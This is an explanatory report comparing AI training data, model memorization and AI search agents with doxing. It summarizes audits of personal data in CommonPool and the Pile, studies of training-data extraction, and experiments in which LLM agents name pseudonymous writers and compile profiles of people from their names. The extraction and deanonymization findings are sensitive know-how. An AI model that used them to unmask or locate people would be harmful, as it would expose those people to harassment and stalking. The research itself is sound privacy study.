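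Kaufman replied to critics that the dataset "contains almost no information that isn't on Facebook". *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era* (Zimmer 2015) reports that the researchers also compared their work to "sitting in a public square" and taking notes. But the housing records came from the college, so the dataset combined facts that no one could have found together on Facebook. The team also apparently used Harvard students as research assistants, who may have been able to see profiles hidden from outsiders. And someone taking notes in a square doesn't usually record everyone there for four years and then share the notes. Doing that is closer to Larry Hunter's example of neighbors pooling what they see from their windows.

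The sociologists suspended access to the data in October 2008. Fewer than 20 researchers had it by then, and each presumably kept a copy. The Chronicle reported in 2011 that no student seemed to have been harmed.

The second case had far fewer safeguards. In May 2016 two Danish students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, politics, drug use and sexual preferences. Zimmer (2016) reports in *OkCupid Study Reveals the Perils of Big-Data Science* that when Kirkegaard was asked whether they had anonymized the data, he replied, "No. Data is already public." They wrote in their draft paper that releasing the data "merely presents it in a more useful form".

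The claim that the data was public was only partly true. *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (Hackett, 2016) explains that anyone could find users' ages, photographs and sexual orientation through Google. Answers to some 2,600 survey questions were visible only to people who had logged in and answered the same question themselves. Before the release, a stranger who wanted to read someone's answers to 500 questions would have had to answer all 500. The "more useful form" that the release gave psychologists also let a stranger or a jealous former partner look up a person's answers by username in a file.

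In *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset* (2016), the students Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær write that matching users to their Facebook accounts by hand would be too arduous to do to many people, but that facial recognition could automate it. The dataset contained no photographs, and they call whether to release them a difficult ethical question. They thereby concede that making public facts easier to connect can matter morally, which contradicts their defense that the data was already public.

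Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær also point out that many people had scraped OkCupid before with little uproar, which they take as evidence that scraping is normal. But as far as the two students knew, the earlier scrapers had not shared their data, so the contrast could equally mean that people object more to publication than to collection. The explicit content and Kirkegaard's curt replies may also have contributed to the uproar over the students' dataset. The host removed the file after OkCupid made a copyright claim, as Retraction Watch reported in *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016). The Danish data protection agency dropped its inquiry in 2017.

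The OkCupid release meets Douglas's basic definition of doxing, which doesn't require malice. It fits his refined definition less well, because the site already connected each username to its answers and the file mostly made that connection easier to find. Identifying the users would have created new connections. A scholar quoted by Hackett thought this would be easy for more than 10,000 of them, but that was an untested prediction.

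### Doxing and AI feature by feature

The table compares doxing with the three stages at which an AI system involves personal information: a dataset, a model trained on it, and a product that people can question. The comparison assumes a published dataset, such as DataComp CommonPool or LAION-5B, and a product that can search the web.

| Feature | Doxing | Published dataset | Trained model | Product people query |
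|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | To expose someone | To share data for research or training | To build general abilities | The company's is to answer questions; a user's may be to find someone |
| Chosen target | A person or a list of people | None | None | Whomever the user asks about |
| Public release | Yes | Yes | Sometimes of the parameters, not of the source text | No; each answer goes to one user, who may publish it |
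| Ease of access | Anyone can read the page | Someone must download and search the data | Someone must find a prompt that works, and the model must have retained the fact | Anyone can ask by name |
| Permanence | Copies survive deletion | Copies survive withdrawal | Hard to remove a single fact | Web results can change when the page does |
| Verifiability | High, if it includes documents or details people can check | High, since it points to the original | Low; the answer may be invented | Higher, if it links to its sources |
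| Consent of the person described | None | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none |

Lack of consent is the only feature that doxing shares with every stage. Doxing also involves intent and a chosen target, which are absent from the dataset and the model but can be present when somebody uses the product, as when a stalker asks for a woman's address.

Collecting training data can resemble doxing even when the collector doesn't mean to expose anyone. Anderson and Wood's typology includes unintentional doxing. Intention affects how much blame the publisher deserves, but a person whose address gets out through carelessness needs new locks just as much as one whose enemy posted it.

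A more important difference is that training data doesn't single anyone out as a target. Harassers generally need a reason to pick somebody as well as a way to reach them, and a dox supplies both. Readers of the Nuremberg Files learned whom to hate and where to find them. A dataset that contains someone's address among billions of other items gives nobody a reason to look for that address.

### The dataset

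A targeting dox is dangerous because it makes someone's address easier for the public to find. A company that scrapes web pages and keeps the copies on its own servers does not make any of the information in them easier to find, so at this stage the resemblance to doxing is weak. The people described could still object that nobody asked them, that they have lost some control over their information, or that employees or hackers might read it. The argument about consent is stronger without the comparison to doxing.

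A published dataset is different because it is a compilation that other people can search. How closely it resembles a dox depends largely on how it is organized. The OkCupid file grouped information by person, so each entry was a short dossier. A web scrape groups information by page or image. It may contain a woman's employer, her street and her daughter's school in three unconnected places. Anyone who wants to know about her still has to combine them, though a program can make this easier by searching the whole collection for her name.

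Exposure is also less permanent when a dataset publishes links instead of copies. If the owner of a photograph takes it off the web, later downloads of CommonPool will not include it, though earlier ones will still contain it. The OkCupid file held copies, so users who deleted their profiles stayed in it. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær answered that the Internet Archive preserves old web pages anyway. That reply is fair for public profile pages, but less so for answers that visitors had to log in to see.

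Some researchers now design their data releases with this problem in mind. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues collected 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI. They write that posting publicly is not implicit consent to research. Their public dataset contains summaries instead of the posts, so that readers can't search for the wording and find the author. This protects people's obscurity but leaves out some detail that other researchers might have wanted.

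The doxing analogy therefore applies to datasets when they are published. Releasing information organized by person can do to thousands of people what a doxer does to one, although it does not direct anyone's hostility at them. Releasing an unsorted scrape can do this only to the extent that someone can and does search it for a name.

### The trained model

Developers such as OpenAI respond to this comparison by saying that training extracts patterns from many people's text and does not build profiles of individuals. If the model only learned how sentences work, a woman whose blog was in the training data would be like one of the millions of people whose answers make up a census average.

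Computer scientists state what this would require precisely as differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record in the data. As Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini explain it informally, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small chance, δ, that the limit fails. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, but it is nearly 3,000 when ε is 8, which makes the guarantee fairly weak at that level.

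Ordinary training sets no such limit, partly because setting one has made models much less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, the best systems trained without any guarantee were right at least 86.7 percent of the time. A system trained from scratch with a guarantee of ε = 8 was right 39.2 percent of the time. Developers often compromise by training first on public web data without protection and then on private data with it. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling the result "privacy-preserving", because the model could still leak people's details from the web data, which the developer hadn't considered worth protecting.

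Even differential privacy gives weaker protection to a fact that appears in several records, because it protects each record rather than the fact itself. In its simplest form, it lets one record change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For a fact that appears in five records, the limit is e^(5ε), so with ε at 1 it rises from about 2.7 to 148. Brown and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that the method works for information with clear borders and that conversation has none, because Alice's divorce, for example, is in Bob's messages as well as her own.

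Whether this matters in practice depends on how often ordinary models retain facts about particular people. Mireshghallah and Li think the danger of models repeating web text word for word is overrated, especially for passages that appeared fewer than four times in training. If they are right, people protected by practical obscurity have relatively little to fear from a model's memory, because a model is least likely to retain a fact that appears on a single little-read page. Someone whose dox others had reposted many times would be an exception. But Brown and colleagues wrote in 2022 that models are especially likely to memorize unusual passages, which tend to be the sensitive ones.

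A model can also expose people whose data it was not trained on because, as Weidinger and colleagues note, it may correctly infer something about a person purely from correlations in other people's data. The computer in Mainz's example did this when it predicted Jones's politics from his truck. If such a prediction harms Jones, leaving his own posts out of the training data would not have helped him, so his complaint has to be about the prediction or how somebody used it, not about the collection of his posts.

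An answer drawn only from a model's parameters also lacks the proof that a dox provides. In Douglas's terms, it is closer to gossip, like telling a friend about the man in the pink tutu without showing the photograph. The answer may be wrong, and the user can't tell from it where the information came from. False answers can still hurt people, as inaccurate doxing does, but a user who wants to find someone will have to check the answer elsewhere, which offsets some of the work the model saved.

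The only part of the analogy that remains is Weidinger and colleagues' claim that a model can affect someone as a doxer would by disclosing their private details. This claim applies to particular disclosures, so training a model that never makes one does not have that effect.

### The product and the search engine

Weidinger and colleagues observe that search engines already let people find private information that doxers have posted. A developer could argue from this that a chatbot adds nothing when it gives an address that anyone could find by typing a name into a search engine.

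The strength of this defense depends on how much effort the search engine leaves to the user. In the earlier example of 10,000 strangers hostile to a woman, suppose her address takes twenty minutes to piece together from search results. If 12 percent of them would do that work and 20 percent would ask a chatbot one question, the chatbot raises the number able to act from 1,200 to 2,000. If the address is the first search result, the two numbers are almost the same. These figures are invented, but they show why the existence of search engines can't settle the question by itself, since a product can reduce the effort of finding someone even when that effort was already small.

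Search engines also leave the combining to the user. A list of links might include a staff page, a race result and a photograph of a front door, and the reader has to notice that they concern the same woman. A product that reads the pages and writes a paragraph about her makes that connection for the user. It can also mistakenly merge two people with the same name, which a careful reader of the original pages might avoid.

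The product still doesn't publish anything, since only the user who asked sees the answer. That puts it outside Douglas's definition, but private disclosure can also do harm. Rebecca Schaeffer's killer got her address through a private investigator, who is a better comparison for this stage than a doxer. Like the investigator, the company answers a client's question about a third person, may not know why the client is asking, and could refuse. On this comparison, the user is responsible for choosing the target and for what they intend to do, and the company is responsible for what it looks up and for whom.

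The aggregation version of the analogy is therefore strongest here, where one system finds scattered facts, connects them and can infer new ones. This comparison doesn't depend on how the developer collected the training data, because a model trained only on licensed novels could do the same thing with good enough search tools.

### The case for using public data

Comparing data collection with doxing can hide what people lose when public data is restricted, since a doxer's victim rarely gets anything in return. In *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011), the legal scholar Jane Bambauer, writing as Jane Yakowitz, argued that research data is a shared resource like a common pasture. Each person can gain a little privacy by withdrawing their data while still benefiting from research on everyone else's, but if many people do so, the resource becomes worthless. She also argued that critics had exaggerated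 how often anyone identifies people in properly anonymized data.

"Tastes, Ties, and Time" illustrates the loss. By 2011, the team had received more than 200 requests from researchers since it stopped sharing the data. Nobody could identify a student who had been harmed, but none of those researchers could use what the Chronicle called a mother lode of social science data. AI developers can similarly argue, on a larger scale, that one person's pages contribute almost nothing to a model, but that a model trained on very little text would be of little use to anyone.

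Bambauer's argument doesn't carry over to web scraping unchanged, because it concerned data from which researchers had removed identifying details, and web pages are full of names. The benefits and risks are also distributed differently, since a useful model helps many people a little, while the harm from a disclosed address may fall entirely on one woman hiding from a former husband. Adding up the benefits doesn't answer her complaint if the developer could have protected her with little effort.

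Developers can often get at least part of the benefit of public training data without including private people's details. A model can learn how people write emails without retaining anyone's phone number, and it needs facts about presidents more than facts about private citizens. Brown and colleagues would go further and train only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini considered it an open question whether such carefully chosen data could provide similar benefits, since much of the value seemed to come from huge, unsorted collections. The case for open data is therefore a good reason to let developers learn from public text, but a much weaker reason to leave private people's contact details in it or to build a product that looks them up on request.

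## What personal data training sets contain and what models repeat

Developers who want to keep private people's details out of a model first have to find those details in the training data. A web scrape is too large for anyone to read, so they rely on automatic filters, which miss many personal details and flag a lot of text that isn't personal.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, by downloading a random 0.1 percent of it, or 12.8 million samples, in April 2025. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. They ran software that reads text inside images, then flagged samples using keyword searches and Presidio, a Microsoft tool for detecting personal information. They checked the flagged samples by eye before counting them, because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers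 or bank accounts.

Researchers examining the CommonPool dataset found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, though most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities. They did not estimate how many such documents the whole dataset contains. One Social Security number appeared in a military document posted from a social media account under the name on the document. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the number out of the dataset.

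A keyword search of the text in images found 3,770 possible résumés, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. Hong and colleagues then searched for each person online and confirmed 168 of the résumés. They counted a résumé as confirmed only if a LinkedIn profile, news story or similar page with the same name matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and college.

CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, using a detection program that found about 91 percent of faces in a test by CommonPool's curators. Hong and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. It flagged faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's program had found none. Hong and colleagues inspected these images and confirmed that 854 showed real people. The rest were drawings or false alarms.

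| Confirmed item | Found | Samples searched | Estimate for all 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé of a person with a public online presence | 168 | 12.8 million | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Image of a real face that the blurring program missed | 854 | 100,000 | 100 to 119 million |

Each confirmed résumé represents 1,000 in the full dataset, which gives an estimate of 168,000, and each missed face represents 128,000, which gives 109 million. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, widened because the team made several estimates at once. They account for sampling error but not for anything overlooked in the searches. The other 637 legible résumés may also describe real people who have no public profile, so the true number of résumés could be several times higher.

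Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognize. But 52 of the 854 images also had a name in the caption or the picture. Scaling up in the same way gives nearly 7 million images with a name and an unblurred face, although some of the faces would be too small to identify anyone.

The résumés matter more for aggregation because, unlike most of a web scrape, a résumé contains personal details that its subject has already compiled for employers. Of the 168 résumés, 112 listed a physical address. Some listed a date of birth, a disability or a criminal record, and some included contact details for references or the birth dates of the person's children. Confirmed résumés made up only about one in 76,000 samples.

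### Why the filters missed so much

CommonPool's curators blurred faces but did not remove identifying text, so a blurred photograph could still have a caption naming the person in it. A filter that checks only captions would miss an address inside a picture of a résumé. Image files also contain hidden data, including location coordinates like those Creepy plotted on its maps. When Hong and colleagues rechecked 5,000 files with location tags, 28.6 percent contained precise coordinates, and about 6 percent of those also contained somebody's full name.

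Text is easier to search than images, but an audit of a text collection had similar problems. Subramani and colleagues searched the Pile, a public 2020 collection of 383 billion tokens, for three kinds of personal information with a fixed format. They checked a sample of the results by hand to estimate how many were real.

| Type | Flagged | Estimated real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
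| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Many ordinary numbers look like phone numbers. For example, 2147483647 is the largest whole number many programs can store, and it begins with a Dallas area code. A developer who deleted everything flagged as a phone number would remove three or four harmless numbers for each real one. The estimates also leave out whatever the search missed, as well as names and street addresses, which have no fixed format.

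A language model used to filter out personal data can miss people's names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 12,000 real names that could also refer to something other than a person, and found that the models often overlooked them. Such a filter would therefore protect people with such names less than people with easily recognized ones, such as John Smith.

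### Why deleting data does not change a trained model

Removing an item from CommonPool doesn't remove it from copies that users have already made. Hugging Face had recorded 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, which it distributes. Removal also doesn't affect any model trained on those copies. The item's influence on the model's parameters is mixed with that of billions of other items, so the developer has no separate record of it to delete.

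Getting personal data removed from a training set can be difficult, and removal does not change models already trained on it. An artist found her medical photographs in the dataset LAION-5B. When someone asked for leaked medical records to be removed from it, one of its creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and its developers released a cleaned version in August 2024. Stable Diffusion and other image generators had already been trained on parts of the original. Mireshghallah and Li report that users of xAI's chatbot Grok can similarly opt out of future training, but that xAI cannot remove already processed data from its models.

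### What makes a model repeat personal details

A model won't necessarily repeat personal details from its training data, but it can. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered training passages, some containing personal information, from OpenAI's early model GPT-2. Researchers have since focused on which details models retain and why.

In the test of 483 items by Subramani and colleagues, the share of email addresses that a model reproduced exactly rose from 2 percent with 160 million parameters to 20 percent with 6.9 billion, while the share of phone numbers stayed below 5 percent at every size. This may be because an email address often consists of a name and an employer, both of which may appear in the text just before it, so the model can partly infer the address, whereas it has to memorize a phone number digit by digit. If so, the figure for email addresses somewhat overstates memorization.

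Real web text makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition, because passages that many sites copy may also be simpler or more predictable. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing biographies and randomly choosing how many times each appeared in the training data, from zero to 256. Each biography included details such as a birthday, a university, an occupation and an email address. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text with the biographies mixed in.

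Models memorized more of the passages that were repeated more often, and the larger model needed fewer repetitions. For the same number of repetitions, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. Memorization therefore depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the training data. A dox reposted 16 times is more likely to be memorized from a small specialized dataset than from a scrape of the whole web.

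Wei and colleagues also found that retention depended on when in training they inserted the biographies. The finished model did not retain biographies inserted only during the first quarter of training, but it retained more when they were inserted only during the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

### How later training changes the risk

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they continue training it on a smaller, specialized dataset. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that medical models kept a substantial part of what they had memorized after fine-tuning, whereas later training buried older personal details in the early-insertion experiment.

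Fine-tuning can even make a model produce personal details that it did not produce at first. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on text containing real email addresses, each of which occurred only once. They saved the model at intervals and tested which addresses it would produce. Some addresses that the model did not produce soon after training on them appeared later, once it had trained on similar ones. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses.

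Some addresses seem to surface late because they overlap with other addresses in the training data. If a model has seen one John's address, training on text about other Johns can make it more likely to repeat the first John's. Borkar and colleagues tested this with 177 addresses that a model began to repeat only after further training. They removed the overlapping text from the data used in that further training and trained again, and the model then repeated only 10 of the 177.

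One person's decision to share data can expose someone else. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the fine-tuning data, the number they could recover rose from 57 to 283. Addresses already in the smallest dataset also became up to about 7.5 times easier to recover, although those addresses had not changed.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Most tests of memorization check only the model's single most likely continuation. In ordinary use, a chatbot chooses partly at random among likely words, so the same request can get different answers. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure how likely a passage is to appear at least once in many attempts.

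Suppose one attempt produces the passage with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent after 100 attempts and 63 percent after 1,000, and it passes 90 percent after 2,302.

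Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pythia models would reproduce 10,000 passages of email from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. In the usual test, where the model chooses the most likely word at each step, the version with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3 percent of the passages. Given enough random attempts, it reproduced up to 9 percent. For the version with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.1 and 16.1 percent. One passage failed the usual test because the model ranked a single correct word second, but the model reproduced it in about one in six random attempts.

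Given enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by chance. To check, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data. They counted an email as recovered if the model had at least a 90 percent chance of producing it within 500,000 attempts. By that measure, the model recovered 0.3 percent of these emails, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails. Nearly all the successes therefore came from memorization.

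Someone looking for a stranger's address must also recognize the right answer. If p is 0.001, a thousand attempts yield on average one correct address and 999 other outputs. Hayes and colleagues note that people can check some secrets elsewhere, as a thief can test a credit card number. An address is harder to check without a public register, and anyone with access to a register could have looked there first. The formula therefore measures the risk well for card numbers and passwords, but overstates what a model adds for someone looking for an address. A company can also limit the number of attempts.

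### One mention and many

The *Hubble* experiment gives the clearest evidence that a person mentioned once is less exposed than one mentioned often. Wei and colleagues tried to tell from a model's behavior whether a biography had been in its training data. The table shows the best result for their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the chance that the test ranks a biography from the training data above one that wasn't in it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

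| Times the biography appeared | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 |

A single appearance left almost no detectable trace. This supports Mireshghallah and Li's view that models are unlikely to repeat passages that appear fewer than four times. Information mentioned only once can still be exposed, since every email address that Borkar and colleagues recovered occurred only once in their data. But their dataset was small and came at the end of training, and both conditions increased memorization in *Hubble*. Their model was also trained on the data three times in the experiment that added addresses.

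How accurately a model repeats personal details also depends on how much the questioner already knows. When Wei and colleagues supplied most of a biography that had appeared 16 times in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the missing detail correctly almost every time. It did much worse when given only a name. A stranger looking someone up usually starts with just a name, and anyone who could supply the rest of the biography would already have most of the dossier.

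Retaining one passage is also different from combining several. Suppose a woman's address, workplace and daily routine each appear once, on three separate pages, and a model has a 5 percent chance of retaining each. If the chances are independent, it will retain all three in only about one in 8,000 cases. If a doxer has instead put the three facts in one post and other people have copied it 50 times, the model may well retain the whole post, in which the doxer has already combined the facts. Memorization can spread an existing dossier to new readers, which harms the person in it, but it is weak evidence that models assemble dossiers from scattered facts. A model may not retain even a single document whole, since Wei and colleagues found that a model could memorize one fact from a biography and not another.

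Two of their other results are more relevant to aggregation. They trained some models on reworded versions of each biography. At high repetition, the larger of these models was better at answering from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. It had apparently learned facts about the person, not just a string of words. That increases the risk for someone whom many sites describe in different ways. But every version contained the same facts, so the experiment did not test whether a model can combine facts from separate pages.

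The other result came from chat logs attached to invented usernames. Given a description of a speaker's personality, the larger model picked the right username from ten candidates at best 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Given a username and asked to pick the matching description, it did little better than guessing. A model can make such connections from its parameters alone, but they were unreliable even after 64 repetitions.

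### Filtering and removing duplicates

A filter that misses some of the personal data in a training set can shift the risk of exposure to the people whose data remains. Borkar and colleagues removed every email address that their test had recovered and fine-tuned the model again from the start. The test no longer recovered those addresses, but it recovered others, and it took four rounds before it found none. The newly exposed addresses had probably been close to memorized already, because they were unusually predictable to the original model. Models retrained without any removals exposed fewer new addresses, so random variation in training doesn't explain the result.

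Removing duplicate passages directly reduces repetition. The *Hubble* scores suggest that cutting a biography from 16 copies to one would make an easily detected passage barely detectable. Removing the extra copies also loses little useful training data, since a model rarely needs the same page 16 times. But software that looks for copies will miss a dox that someone has rewritten, and the reworded biographies show that a model can still learn the facts from such text.

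Wei and colleagues also suggest two precautions: training on more text overall and placing sensitive text early in training. Developers have to find sensitive text before they can place it early, so this depends on the same imperfect filters. Training on more text makes each item a smaller share of the data but may also add more people's details.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can protect sensitive items in training data without anyone having to find them. At each step of training, the developer caps how much any one piece of text can change the parameters, then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. The model can still learn patterns that appear in thousands of texts, but the noise mostly hides details that appear in only one.

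*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that a Google team trained this way from the beginning. Its guarantee of ε = 2 is much stricter than the ε = 8 of the image model described earlier. The team tested about a million training passages and detected no memorization, exact or approximate. The earlier Gemma models in the comparison, trained without the guarantee, had all memorized a measurable amount.

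The protection made the model much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11 percent, compared with 40 percent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The team judged VaultGemma about as useful as an unprotected model from five years earlier.

The guarantee also covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, so it weakens when text is repeated, and the team's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. In the simplest form of the guarantee, seven copies raise the limit from e² (about 7) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million), which is too high to offer real protection. The test still found no memorization, so the method worked better in practice than is guaranteed for repeated text.

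A common compromise is to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini objected that this leaves the original web data unprotected. It also still makes the model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, then had it write articles on the same topics. The table shows the average share of its claims that the real articles supported, according to an automatic checker.

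| Fine-tuning | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |

Fine-tuning with ε = 8 did not improve the model's knowledge of the AI topics. A model trained with differential privacy learned a fact only if it recurred several times. The method is meant to prevent a model from learning details such as a private person's phone number. But Ramesh and colleagues found that the model made more false statements instead of just leaving out what it had failed to learn. Inventing an address for a named person protects that person's privacy, but it may send a harasser to someone else's house.

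### Unlearning

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It would be the natural remedy for someone who finds their details in a dataset after a model has been trained on it, but it doesn't yet work precisely enough. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their largest model, aiming to remove half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half. All three weakened the model's recall of the biographies they were meant to remove, but also damaged its recall of the rest.

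The most reliable alternative is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Doing this for every request would be too expensive, so developers would have to handle requests in batches, and a person's details would stay in the model until the next batch. Borkar and colleagues used this method to remove email addresses. It worked for the people whose addresses they deleted, but it exposed the addresses of others who had made no request.

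## What happens when AI systems search for and combine facts about a person

A model that has memorized almost nothing about a private person can still use a search tool to find the pages that mention them and connect the facts, as a doxer would. Researchers have mostly studied other risks. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92 percent were about memorized training data or keeping users' conversations secure, and less than 8 percent dealt with inference, leaks by AI agents or the gathering of public facts about a person.

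In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that large language models (LLMs) can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute and mentions watching *Twin Peaks* after coming home from school. Hook turns are a peculiarity of Melbourne's streets, and the series first aired in 1990, so a model can infer the writer's city and approximate age. A well-informed person could do the same. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) points out that LLMs in general pick up the same clues as a skilled investigator, but at a much lower cost.

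### Naming the writer behind a pseudonym

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could work out a person's name from details such as their city and age. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. The agent then searched the web and either named the person or gave no answer. The team repeated the test on two small groups of Reddit users and on scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI.

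| People in the test | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |
| Scientists in published interviews | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | 82% |

The third column shows the agent's recall, and precision is again the share of its answers that were right. The last row is less certain than the others because Anthropic had published the interviews without names, so the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

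Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. For the Hacker News users, each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6. A data broker may charge about as much for the address of someone whose name the buyer already knows, so an agent saves a stalker little money when looking for an address. But brokers don't ordinarily sell the name behind a pseudonym, and finding one previously took an investigator's time.

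The Hacker News users were easy to identify because they had never tried to hide who they were. The people discussing careers were harder to identify because many of their posts, once stripped of direct identifiers, mentioned no particular employer or project. Identification therefore depends heavily on what a person has revealed, and another of the team's experiments measured this effect.

That experiment used 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both on a large general forum and on smaller specialized ones. The researchers treated each person's comments in the two places as if they came from two accounts, which the system had to match using only opinions about films. The table shows the share of users it matched when the researchers set its confidence threshold so that 90 percent of its answers were correct.

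| Films the person discussed in both places | Users | Matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

An AI system can identify almost nobody from an opinion about one film, but it can identify nearly half of the people who give opinions about ten. Combining opinions narrows down who someone is in the same way as combining a ZIP code with a birth date, but the opinions are unstructured remarks, which earlier programs could not easily compare. People who discuss more films also tend to write more about each, so the number of films may not explain the whole increase.

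The team also tried a search that a stalker might make, starting with a known person and looking for what they write under a pseudonym. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system found the right account for 45 percent of the people at 99 percent precision. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent. The system's success rate fell slowly as the number of accounts grew. At 90 percent precision, it fell from 68 percent with 1,000 accounts to 55 percent with 89,000.

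### Who gets named by mistake

If a system with 90 percent precision names 1,000 people as having written hateful posts, about 100 of them didn't write those posts. Someone who uses the list to harass people will harass those 100 too, and they can't protect themselves by being careful about what they write.

The number of mistakes can also be much higher outside the laboratory. In most of these experiments, every account belonged to somebody the system could find. In practice, many pseudonymous writers will not be among the candidates at all, and any name the system gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula:

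precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. T is the share of those accounts that the system names correctly, and M is the share it names wrongly. F is the share of the remaining accounts for which it gives a name anyway.

Suppose somebody runs a fairly cautious system on 10,000 accounts, and T is 45 percent, M is 2 percent and F is 3 percent. These figures are invented.

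| Accounts whose owner is among the candidates | People named correctly | People named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 200 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 290 | 61% |
| 100 | 45 | 299 | 13% |

The system performs equally well in all three rows, but false alarms matter more when real matches are rare, as with the program that Snyder and colleagues used to find doxes. Someone working through the members of a forum usually can't know which row applies.

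A user can reduce errors by accepting only the answers in which the system is most confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system would still name 9 percent of the findable people at 90 percent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because it comes from a test on about 5,000 accounts without a match. The system must have named nobody for any of them at the chosen level of confidence, since a single wrong name would have cut the estimated precision to about 4 percent. The test shows that the system can make very few errors, but 5,000 accounts are too few to show how it performs when matches are that rare.

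### Building a profile from a name

Chen and colleagues studied a task closer to compiling a dossier. Their agent started with a person's full name and main affiliation and collected whatever it could find about them on the public web. The subjects, who had all consented, were 30 first authors from a computer science conference. The researchers checked by hand whether each fact was true and belonged to the right person. They also had human experts do the agent's task.

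| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Share accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile compiled with Gemini cost less than $3. It contained an average of about seven claims that failed the check, compared with about 21 for GPT-4.1. The experts made no errors but found far fewer facts. The agent's advantage was partly in quantity, since many of its facts concerned accomplishments such as prizes and publications, and more facts of this kind are of little use to a stalker. The study doesn't report recall in the usual sense, because nobody knows how many facts about a person the web contains.

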